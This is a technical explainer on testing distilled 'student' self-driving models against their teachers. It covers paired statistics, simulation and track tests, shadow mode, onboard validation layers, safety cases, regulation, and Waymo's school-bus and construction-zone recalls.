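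NVIDIA's open-loop figures for its teacher and student don't show which model is better, because the test conditions differ. According to 雷峰网, the student, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has a minADE₆ of 0.52 m, measured over five seconds on 1,392 samples. NVIDIA gives 0.911 m for the teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, measured over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 samples that it describes as challenging. Errors grow with time, so the longer period alone would raise Super's figure.

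The test clips must also be new to the model. The Qwen team used human ratings from the validation scenes of WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of unusual situations, as a reward in training. The model's rater score rose from 7.95 to 8.45 on those scenes, where the human drivers scored 8.13, but only from 7.78 to 7.91 on scenes it had not trained on.

The developer has to check the teacher's training data for test clips, as well as the student's. If only the teacher trained on the test clips, its score is too high and the student appears to have lost more than it did. If the student trained on test clips that the teacher labelled, the student's score is too high instead.

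### Teacher and student on the same scenes

The developer learns more by putting both models through the same scenes and recording, for each one, which of them passed. The teacher is too slow to drive a car, but a simulator can wait for its answer. Suppose 1,000 scenes give this result:

| | Student passes | Student fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 968 | 12 |
| Teacher fails | 5 | 15 |

The teacher passes 980 scenes and the student 973. The 983 scenes with the same result for both models don't help to decide which is better. That leaves 17 scenes, and if the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other. A sign test calculates how often 17 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5:

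$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{17}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{17}\approx 0.14$$

Chance alone would produce such a split about one time in seven, so the test hasn't shown that the student is worse. It hasn't shown that the student is as good, either. If $b$ scenes favour the teacher, $c$ favour the student and $n$ is the total, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates is

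$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The student's estimated failure rate is 0.7 ± 0.8 percentage points higher than the teacher's, so the student could be anywhere from 0.1 points better to 1.5 points worse. At worst, it would fail in 35 scenes per thousand, compared with the teacher's 20.

Testing both models on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise. If the developer had tested each model on its own set of 1,000 scenes, the same pass rates would have had a margin of error of 1.3 points instead of 0.8, because one set might have been harder than the other.

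Simulated drives can vary from run to run, so some of the 17 differences may be due to chance. Repeating each scene reduces the effect of this variation, but three drives through one junction are less informative than drives through three different junctions. The developer should average the runs for each scene before comparing the models.

Running the same scenes with a third model, identical to the student but trained without the teacher, would show how much of the result is due to distillation. This comparison is useful because KE:SAI's small planner also did well in AlpaSim without a teacher.

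### Showing that a student is no worse

A student can perform much worse than its teacher on a small test without the difference being statistically significant. With ten scenes, the student could fail five that the teacher passes and pass none that the teacher fails, and a two-sided sign test would still give $p=0.06$, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. Applied to a student, it works like this:

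1. Before the test, the developer sets a margin, the largest loss in pass rate that would be acceptable.
2. Both models drive the same scenes.
3. The student passes only if the whole confidence interval for its loss lies below the margin.

In the example, the interval reaches 1.5 points, so the student fails with a margin of one point and passes with a margin of two. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the result could pick two and announce that the student is no worse than its teacher. Almost any student would pass with a wide enough margin, so the developer must base the margin on a judgement about harm before anyone knows the result.

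A strict margin needs many scenes. For an 80% chance that an equally good student passes, the required number is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of scenes on which the models differ and $\delta$ is the margin. If they differ on 1.7% of scenes, as in the example, a margin of one point requires about 1,300 scenes and a margin of half a point about 5,300.

If the developer sets one margin for all scenes, a student can pass even though it fails in every scene of one dangerous type. Suppose a child runs into the road in ten of the 1,000 scenes, and the student hits the child every time but otherwise matches its teacher. Its loss is one point and the interval reaches 1.6 points, so it passes if the allowed margin is two points. The developer needs a separate margin for each type of dangerous scene, and enough scenes of each type to test the student against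 that margin. KE:SAI raises a related problem with averages over several benchmarks, where a better average can hide a weakness in one skill.

Developers should also compare every new student with the same reference. If they instead compare each student with the previous one and allow a loss of one point each time, the score could fall five points over five releases without any release failing the test.

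### Closed-loop results for teacher and student

Closed-loop simulation reveals drift, late braking and failure to recover, none of which appear in an open-loop test.

According to 雷峰网, Alpamayo 2 Edge drove about 15.15 km in AlpaSim for every at-fault collision or departure from the road. The test had 875 scenes, each driven three times. 雷峰网 doesn't say how many events there were, but if each drive covered 200 m, the total was 525 km and Edge had about 35 events. With so few, the true average could be anywhere from about 11 to 22 km, and repeating the scenes makes that range somewhat wider. The scenes probably don't represent ordinary driving, so the average may be different on real roads.

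NVIDIA tested the teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 913 scenes, where it had an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13. This score is also a distance per event. The student, Edge, has a score ten times as high, probably because the two scores count different events. Edge's score covers at-fault collisions and road departures, while NVIDIA's description of Super's score also mentions close encounters, which are far more common.

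The two sets of scenes differ in size, and neither account reports testing both models on the same scenes. How much driving ability Edge kept is therefore unknown, though NVIDIA calls this the key question for an onboard model. Both models can be downloaded, so anyone with enough computing power could test them on the same scenes.

Even scores for the same model can differ widely between laboratories. NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.37 on 913 scenes for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, which Autonomous Vehicle International calls Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The Qwen team ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 916 scenes and got 0.45 counting only at-fault events and 0.23 counting all events. The two tests may have used different scene versions, settings or counting rules. A student's score from one laboratory is therefore not comparable with a teacher's score from another.

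*Qwen-Drive-1.0* also cautions against interpreting an AlpaSim score in isolation, because a car can raise it by hardly driving:

| | Progress | At-fault close encounters | All close encounters | Leaving the road | At-fault score | All-event score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM | 35% | 5% | 56% | 8% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 59% | 11% | 37% | 16% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 48% | 11% | 41% | 12% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
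| SimWAM | 62% | 22% | 35% | 19% | 0.30 | 0.22 |

DriveWAM has the best at-fault score of these four models, but the Qwen team found that it often stood still or moved only briefly. Traffic behind it kept coming too close, which counts as the other drivers' fault. SimWAM instead kept accelerating towards vehicles ahead. Qwen's own model became more cautious after reinforcement learning. It left the road half as often, but its progress fell from 54% to 48%.

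A small student may hesitate in scenes that its teacher interprets correctly. If the developer compares only at-fault events, this hesitation counts as an improvement, so the comparison also needs to include progress and events caused by others.

The simulator should also enforce the student's real computing time. If it pauses until the student answers, a slow student reacts as promptly as a fast one. The AlpaSim challenge, a public competition for driving models, limits each model to 16 GiB of graphics memory and sets a target of a new plan every 0.1 s. According to KE:SAI, the challenge uses thousands of private scenes from ten countries and gives every team the same fixed number of official attempts. Both measures make it harder to tune a model to the test.

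### How realistic is the simulator?

A student can pass in simulation because it drives well or because the simulator is too easy. Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company, has reported a 99.7% match between its simulator and reality.

Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains how the company, which she founded, measures it. Waabi records a real drive and rebuilds the scene in the simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface. The same version of the driving software then drives the simulated truck from the same starting point. The score is

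$$\text{realism}=(1-\text{average relative distance})\times100$$

where the distance is the gap between the real and simulated trajectories.

TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that the company compares many thousands of snippets, each about 20 seconds long. Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck advances 30 m, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 cm. That is 0.33% of the distance travelled, which matches the score.

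Comparing each road drive with its simulated counterpart is much better than comparing averages. Urtasun gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often in the simulator and on the road. In the simulator it may brake because it detects pedestrians who aren't there, and on the road because it detects pieces of tyre that aren't there. The averages match even though the simulator has failed to reproduce the real fault.

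The published details don't support Urtasun's claim that the result is irrefutable evidence that the simulator is faithful. If the error grows in proportion to distance, a truck at 30 m/s could be 1.8 m off after 20 seconds. That is harmless if the error is along an empty road but not if it is sideways, and the formula treats both the same. The average would also be 99.7% if 997 of 1,000 snippets matched perfectly and the other three, which might be the dangerous ones, went completely wrong.

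The five examples Urtasun describes score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all are lane changes or merges on motorways. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, told TTNews that the match was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details.

A realism score also applies only to the driving model it was measured with. Simulated images may contain slight flaws that don't affect a large teacher but confuse a small student, or that make pedestrians easier for the student to recognise, so the developer should repeat the paired drives with each new student. Most crashes can't be paired this way because there is no real drive to compare with, so the developer has to extrapolate the simulator's realism in the worst situations from milder ones.

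### Closed courses

On a closed course, the student controls a real vehicle, and the developer can stage dangerous situations with dummies and professional drivers. These tests cover things a simulator may model incorrectly, such as braking on a wet surface, dirt on the cameras and the delay between the computer and the wheels.

However, the tests cover few situations. If the student fails with probability $p$, it succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, the highest failure rate still plausible after $n$ successes. If the student stops for a dummy child in all 60 attempts, it could still fail up to 5% of the time. The attempts are also alike, so they provide little evidence of how it would respond to a child in a dark coat or on a scooter.

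Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a way to stage more situations on a test track. While a real truck drives, software adds simulated road users to its camera and laser data as the data arrives, and the truck physically brakes or swerves in response. Engineers can also change traffic lights or move a construction zone instantly. Because the added road users come from Waabi's simulator, a flaw in how it draws pedestrians would affect both these track tests and tests run entirely in simulation.

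### Running silently in cars

Before the student controls a car on a public road, the developer can test it there in shadow mode. A human or an older version of the software drives, while the student receives the live camera images and computes trajectories that the car ignores.

Running the student silently in cars, without letting it control them, tests it on real cameras and the real chip, for hours at a time and in summer heat. Weeks of this in older cars would have been a good chance to notice the kind of overheating that Tesla owners reported with v14 Lite.

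Shadow mode can also find more examples of rare situations than any closed course could provide. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, an emergency that occurs once every 83 hours of driving will happen about 120 times a day. The car can save the clips where the student would have acted differently from the driver, and the developer can run the teacher on them later in the data centre.

Shadow mode is an open-loop test. The driver keeps the car on course, so the student never has to recover from its own mistakes. If the student would have turned left while the driver went straight, the test can't show what would have happened after the turn. A disagreement isn't necessarily the student's error, either, since the driver may have been wrong.

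The student and the car's current software can also agree when both are wrong. If the current software is an earlier student of the same teacher, both may overlook the same object, and the car saves no clip. A human driver is a better reference in this respect because a person's mistakes have other causes.

### How many miles would be enough?

The student eventually has to drive on public roads. The rule used for the dummy child also applies to miles driven. If no events occur in $n$ miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about $3/n$ per mile.

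*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Smith (2018) quotes this as the report's main example in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety.

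The US rate for 2025 was almost the same, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and the test gets longer as the human rate falls.

These rates count deaths. The website Driverless Future argues that a test of drivers should count fatal crashes instead, because one crash can kill several people. In the figures it cites, 32,166 crashes caused 35,091 deaths. If that ratio still holds, the 2025 rate is about 1.01 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

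| Human rate to match, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 1.10 deaths (2025) | 272 million |
| 0.99 deaths (first quarter of 2026) | 303 million |
| 1.01 fatal crashes (2025, estimated) | 297 million |

One fatal crash during the test would raise the last figure from 297 million to about 470 million miles. Earlier models relied on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for so few crashes, so *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) presents a method for up to ten fatal crashes.

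Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. The same paper cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, cars with 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, 20% below the human rate, would have 44 deaths. Human drivers would have about 55, which is roughly the most that chance would plausibly produce when 44 are expected.

The problem is worse for students, because each one is a new driver. A company that drove four million miles a week with a single student would need almost a year and a half to reach 297 million miles, and it would probably have replaced the student several times by then. A carmaker with a different student for each of six kinds of car would have to collect the miles six times over. How far one student's miles count as evidence for the next depends on how alike the two are, so the developer still needs paired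 tests to compare them.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common. If human drivers had some type of crash once per million miles, three million miles without one would be enough to show that the student has them no more often. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, especially if the student drives poorly in rare, high-speed situations.

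### When the driver, the simulator and the critic share an ancestor

Real miles accumulate slowly, so most of the evidence about a new student has to come from simulation, and there is too much of it for people to review. Waymo says its evaluation model, the Critic, examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation.

Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from one network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it into a large teacher for each task and distils each teacher into a student. The Driver's student runs in the car, the Simulator's student generates test drives, and the Critic's student checks driving logs for mistakes. Waymo needs the Simulator and Critic students because their teachers are too big to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, even in the cloud.

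Distillation can therefore weaken the test as well as the driver. If the Simulator's student can no longer generate some of the rare events that its teacher could, the Driver's test is easier because it omits those events.

Suppose the foundation model's training data contains very few cyclists towing low trailers, and the model represents one as a cyclist alone. The Driver may then cut in too soon after overtaking. The Simulator is unlikely to generate such a trailer, so testing would probably miss the fault. If it happens on the road, the Critic may classify it as a normal overtaking manoeuvre. A wrong assumption about behaviour could go undetected in the same way. If all three models predict that pedestrians at a certain type of crossing will wait, the simulated pedestrians wait, and the Driver appears safe in testing.

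The size of the effect depends on how strongly the Driver's and Critic's errors are correlated. Suppose the Driver makes a serious mistake in one of 1,000 drives and the Critic overlooks 5% of serious mistakes in general. If the errors are independent, one drive in 20,000 contains a serious mistake that the Critic overlooks. If the Critic overlooks 60% of this Driver's serious mistakes, the rate is about one in 1,700, a difference that would not show up in either the Driver's error rate or the Critic's average.

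A mistake that the Critic misses also goes uncorrected, because Waymo's process for improving the Driver starts from the events that the Critic flags. The Simulator and Critic test the corrections too.

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* quotes two safety researchers who object to this kind of arrangement. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and validate such models.

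Waymo recognises part of the problem, saying that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A Critic derived from the same model as the Driver only partly removes that risk, but Waymo also uses evidence from outside these models. Its engineers examine the most complex cases, riders and local communities report problems, and the company tests on closed courses. Experts review the results before each deployment. The foundation model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, which Waymo says provide verifiable signals for the Critic. A program can check whether two objects overlap without relying on a network's judgement, but only if the model has detected both.

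Outside reports could also show how much the Critic misses. If riders, police and staff report 100 faults and the Critic independently flagged 90 of them, it catches roughly 90% of the faults that people notice. Waymo's two accounts don't include this figure.

Waymo's strongest answer to the concern about shared blind spots is its record without a human driver. Its cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without one, and the company argues that neither simulation nor driving with a test driver can replace those miles. Waymo told Axios that over the first 127 million, its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious or worse injuries as human drivers, and a thirteenth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures come from Waymo's own peer-reviewed research. Injuries can be counted whether or not the Critic recognises the problem that caused them, so if shared blind spots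 often caused serious crashes, the record would probably look much worse.

The record is weaker evidence about very rare failures. If a shared blind spot caused one death every 500 million miles, there would be a 67% chance that it had caused none in 200 million. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the US average. Waymo also drove those miles with successive software versions, so they show that its way of building and testing students has worked so far. A new student has no driverless miles of its own when it is released.

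## Checks in the car and approval for the road

No test finds every fault, so a developer can add an onboard validation layer, a second system in the car that checks each of the student's trajectories before the car follows it. In some countries, an authority has to approve the whole system before it drives, while in others regulators mostly step in after something has gone wrong.

### Checking a trajectory before the car follows it

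A validation layer works in roughly this order:

1. The student proposes a trajectory.
2. The layer compares it with physical limits. Taking a bend with a radius of 50 m at 20 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r=8$ m/s², which tyres can barely provide on dry asphalt and can't provide on a wet road. At 12 m/s, the same bend requires only 2.9 m/s².
3. It checks the trajectory against traffic rules such as speed limits and red lights.
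4. It predicts where other road users will be at the time of each waypoint and looks for overlaps with the car.
5. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. If not, a fallback takes over, such as another of the student's proposals, the rest of the last approved plan or a controlled stop.

Waymo describes its layer as a separate system that checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". The layer is meant to block any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo does not give figures for how often the layer blocks a path or describe what the car does next.

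Waymo calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is more than a list of fixed rules. Learned components can recognise risks that are hard to write down as rules, but, like the student, they can fail in unfamiliar scenes.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but Waymo's foundation model outputs both trajectories and signals for validating them, and the network in the car mirrors that model's structure. If the layer gets its list of objects from the network that plans the path, it will miss any object that the network leaves off the list.

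False alarms limit how strict such a layer can be. A layer that checks ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in 100,000, the car brakes for no reason about once every three hours. A developer can prevent this by loosening the thresholds, but the layer then misses more real dangers.

### AlpaSafe: choosing among eight trajectories

In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) built a small network that chooses among the trajectories that Alpamayo 1.5 generates. In their tests, Alpamayo generated eight for each decision. By default, the car follows the first.

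AlpaSafe has 1.7 million parameters. It receives the eight trajectories and the 4,096 numbers that Alpamayo computes for the last token of its input, which serve as a summary of the scene. For each trajectory, it predicts a score, the risk of a collision and the risk of leaving the road. It then discards any trajectory if another is at least as safe on both risks and safer on one. On average, 2.2 trajectories remain, and AlpaSafe picks the one with the best score.

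To train and test AlpaSafe, the researchers ran all the candidates in AlpaSim, which took 12,600 drives in 525 scenes. They tested it only on scenes it had not trained on. The score is zero if the car has an at-fault collision or leaves the road, and otherwise measures progress.

| | First trajectory (default) | Random choice | AlpaSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision or leaving the road | 6.41% | 6.10% | 4.93% |
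| Picked the best of the eight | 23.9% | 23.8% | 34.8% |
| Average score | 0.564 | 0.566 | 0.573 |

Always picking the best trajectory would have given an average score of 0.625, so AlpaSafe closed only about a sixth of the gap between the default and the best possible score. But it takes 0.75 ms on a workstation graphics card, while simulating one candidate takes almost two minutes.

About half of the safety gain required no information about the scene. A version that received only the trajectories had a failure rate of about 5.65%, evidently because some trajectories are riskier than others in almost any scene.

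AlpaSafe is not a complete validation layer, because it always selects one of the eight trajectories, even if all eight end in a crash. It also depends on the driving model's internal state, so the numbers it uses may contain no information about a pedestrian the model failed to detect. This dependence also means that a developer would have to retrain AlpaSafe for every new student.

Wang and colleagues call their results exploratory because they settled on the selection rule after analysing earlier results on the same scenes. They also tested individual choices rather than a car that uses AlpaSafe for every new plan.

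### GatedVLA: braking when the planner does not

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) describe an entry to the AlpaSim challenge in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. Their driving model often ran into slower or stationary vehicles ahead because its plan did not include braking. They added a separate, off-the-shelf network that detects people and vehicles in the front camera image, and a rule that slows the car along its planned path without changing the steering.

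The rule considers the nearest detected object within 1.3 m of the path. If $d$ is the distance to it and $c$ the speed at which the car is closing in, the remaining margin $g$ and the braking $a$ needed to avoid a collision are

$$g=d-2.5\,\text{m}-0.4\,\text{s}\cdot c\qquad\qquad a=\frac{c^2}{2g}$$

The car brakes if the required braking $a$ exceeds 3 m/s² or no margin is left. Otherwise, if a collision is less than three seconds away, the rule only prevents the car from speeding up. Suppose the car approaches a stopped car at 10 m/s. At 25 m, the required braking is 2.7 m/s², so the rule prevents the car from speeding up but does not make it brake. At 22 m, the required braking is 3.2 m/s², so the car brakes, with a fifth more force than the formula requires.

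The table gives the number of affected scenes out of 150, averaged over two drives in each scene.

| | Driving model alone | With emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 34 | 11 |
| Leaving the road | 22.5 | 29 |
| Straying too far from the recorded path | 10 | 12 |
| Hit from behind | 15 | 24 |
| Average score (0 to 1) | 0.517 | 0.599 |

Emergency braking prevented two thirds of the at-fault collisions, but more cars hit the braking car from behind. The challenge doesn't count these crashes as the braking car's fault, so its score rewards braking that would be dangerous in real traffic. Departures from the road may have increased only because the drives were longer, as with Da Col and colleagues' planner.

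The zone of 1.3 m is a compromise between missed dangers and false alarms. With a wider zone of 1.6 m and a more sensitive trigger, the system would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 recorded frontal collisions. But it would also have braked in 29 of 46 drives that had gone well, mostly for cars parked along the kerb. The final settings gave a second's warning in only 29 of the 41 collisions and still caused braking in 19 of 62 good drives. In the first set of drives with the system switched on, six of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved objects about 2 m to the side, which entered the narrower zone too late or not at all.

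Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned these settings on the same 150 scenes, so the gain may be smaller on other scenes. Neither their experiment nor the one with AlpaSafe used a small student distilled from a larger driving model, and such a student's mistakes might be easier or harder to catch.

### What the checks miss

A validation layer can reject a trajectory only if it fails one of the layer's criteria. Suppose a police officer at a junction holds up a hand while the light is green, and the student misreads the gesture and plans to drive on. The layer accepts the trajectory because it is within the speed limit, runs no red light and crosses nobody's predicted path. A layer that strictly checks traffic law can also reject a correct trajectory, such as driving through a red light when the officer waves the car on.

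Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret such signals, which are still difficult. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions before the officer was temporarily hidden from view. A human driver would remember that the officer was there, but a system that decides mainly from what is visible at that moment may go back to following the traffic light.

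A layer also can't reject a trajectory for a hazard it doesn't perceive. GatedVLA's detector recognises seven kinds of object, all people or vehicles, so the layer would not brake for a mattress. If the student also failed to recognise the mattress, the car would drive into it. A layer with its own radar or laser data is more likely to catch such a hazard, because it can detect a solid object on the road without identifying it.

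A car can also detect a hazard and still fail to respond safely. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A collision check would not help, since water is not an obstacle in the usual sense.

A good validation layer can also hide the faults of a poor student. If a new student proposes twice as many dangerous trajectories as the old one and the layer catches nearly all of them, the crash rate hardly changes. The developer should therefore test each student with the layer off as well as on, and compare how often the layer intervenes for each student.

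### The safety case

To justify letting the car drive, a developer combines all this evidence in a written safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is sufficiently safe for the market. The argument starts with a claim, such as "the car does not hit pedestrians who step out from between parked cars if braking could prevent it", divides it into smaller claims (the cameras detect the pedestrian, the student brakes, the computer responds in time), and gives evidence for each.

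Three standards guide this work. They apply to a distilled student whether or not they mention distillation, because they concern the behaviour of the finished system and the way a company develops it:

- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The system works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation, or a person misuses the system in a foreseeable way. The developer has to look for such situations, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. An emergency that the teacher handles and the student does not is this kind of hazard.
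- ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the training and test data, and monitoring after release.
- UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It asks for a safety case and lists topics that the case has to address, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving.

A software update that replaces the student makes part of the safety case out of date. The table is a reasonable reading of what the developer would have to renew if the car itself stayed the same:

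| Evidence | After a new student |
|---|---|
| Brakes, tyres and sensor range | Still valid |
| Test results of the teacher | Never direct evidence about a student |
| Simulator's match with real drives | Repeat with the new student |
| Closed-loop and track results | Repeat on the version that will run in the car |
| Computing time and heat | Measure again if the network or its number format has changed |
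| Share of dangerous trajectories that the validation layer catches | Measure again |
| Miles driven by earlier students | Only indirect evidence |

A validation layer that caught 99% of the old student's dangerous trajectories may catch a smaller percentage of the new student's if the new student makes different mistakes. This is easy to overlook because the developer may not have changed the layer.

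### Who decides that a car may drive

The rules depend on whether a human supervises. In Level 2 driver assistance, which includes Tesla's v14 Lite, a person watches the road and remains responsible, even if the system does all the steering. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the system alerts them to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions, so it must handle its own failures. A student model that misses a pedestrian once in a million miles might be acceptable at Level 2 if drivers nearly always noticed in time, but unacceptable at Level 4.

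**United Nations.** The UN forum in Geneva where governments agree on common vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the proposal requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. The simulators must also meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). In a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

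The UNECE rules for fully autonomous vehicles leave the choice of training method largely to the manufacturer. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* describes them as outcome-focused, which suggests that a distilled model has to meet the same standard as one trained without a teacher. Distillation would still matter indirectly, because to make a convincing safety case the manufacturer has to explain why results from the teacher, or from an earlier student, are relevant to the model in the car.

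A UN official said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US have endorsed the regulation. Governments still have to apply the rules in their own law before any car can drive under them. ERTICO expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times gives January 2027. The dates may differ because the forum had prepared two separate instruments.

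In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, which means a national authority examines the vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The EU has had specific approval rules for fully automated driving systems since 2022. Member states still control where vehicles with these systems may operate.

**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the government to authorise self-driving vehicles. It sets the goal that they should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

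In the United States, no federal agency approves a driving system before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires a permit and can restrict it.

**China.** In June 2026, the industry ministry was preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval. It includes standardised test scenarios and user training to prevent over-reliance on the system, which is a concern in a country where over 60% of new cars have advanced driver assistance.

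### Releasing a student in stages

A developer can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by installing a new student in a few cars first. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day, and the student has a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 miles. Thirty cars would cover 42,000 miles in a week, with a 34% chance that the fault appears at least once. In the whole fleet, it would appear on average six times a day.

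Staged release therefore works well against common faults, but rare ones usually appear only after the student is in every car. The developer then needs a way to notice them and to restrict or replace the software quickly. Both are easier for a robotaxi company, which owns its cars and can update them all within days, than for a carmaker whose customers decide when to install an update.

### The school bus recall

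*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, documents a fault in driverless software from discovery to repair. Cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the bus turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | New software release |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
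| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate the rising number of cases and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

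The report explains part of the cause. Waymo's software has long included a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified the car as obstructing the school bus, so the car moved on to make room.

The form's field for the cause is blank, and the report contains no mention of distillation or the validation layer. Waymo runs distilled students in its cars, but a new prediction method is not necessarily a new student, and nothing in the report suggests that the fault came from knowledge lost in distillation. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal, so a traffic-law check in the validation layer should in principle have rejected these trajectories. It is unknown whether the layer had such a rule, or whether it relied on the same incorrect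 representation of the scene as the planner.

The case is still relevant to replacing a student, because the feature for priority vehicles became dangerous only when its inputs changed, and a new student can change those inputs in the same way. The developer therefore has to retest old features that depend on the student's predictions, even if nobody has changed the features themselves.

The update may not have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the repair as complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

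*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the first case in Waymo's own timeline did not lead to a citation. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is also looking into the Austin incidents and had not determined their probable cause by September 2026.

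### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo responded to a similar problem with roadworks by restricting freeway driving, a quicker remedy than new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The restriction lasted until the company had taken measures against this. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

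The report gives two possible reasons. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Correcting the first problem would require better perception, and the second different priorities. Waymo updated the software to address both and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

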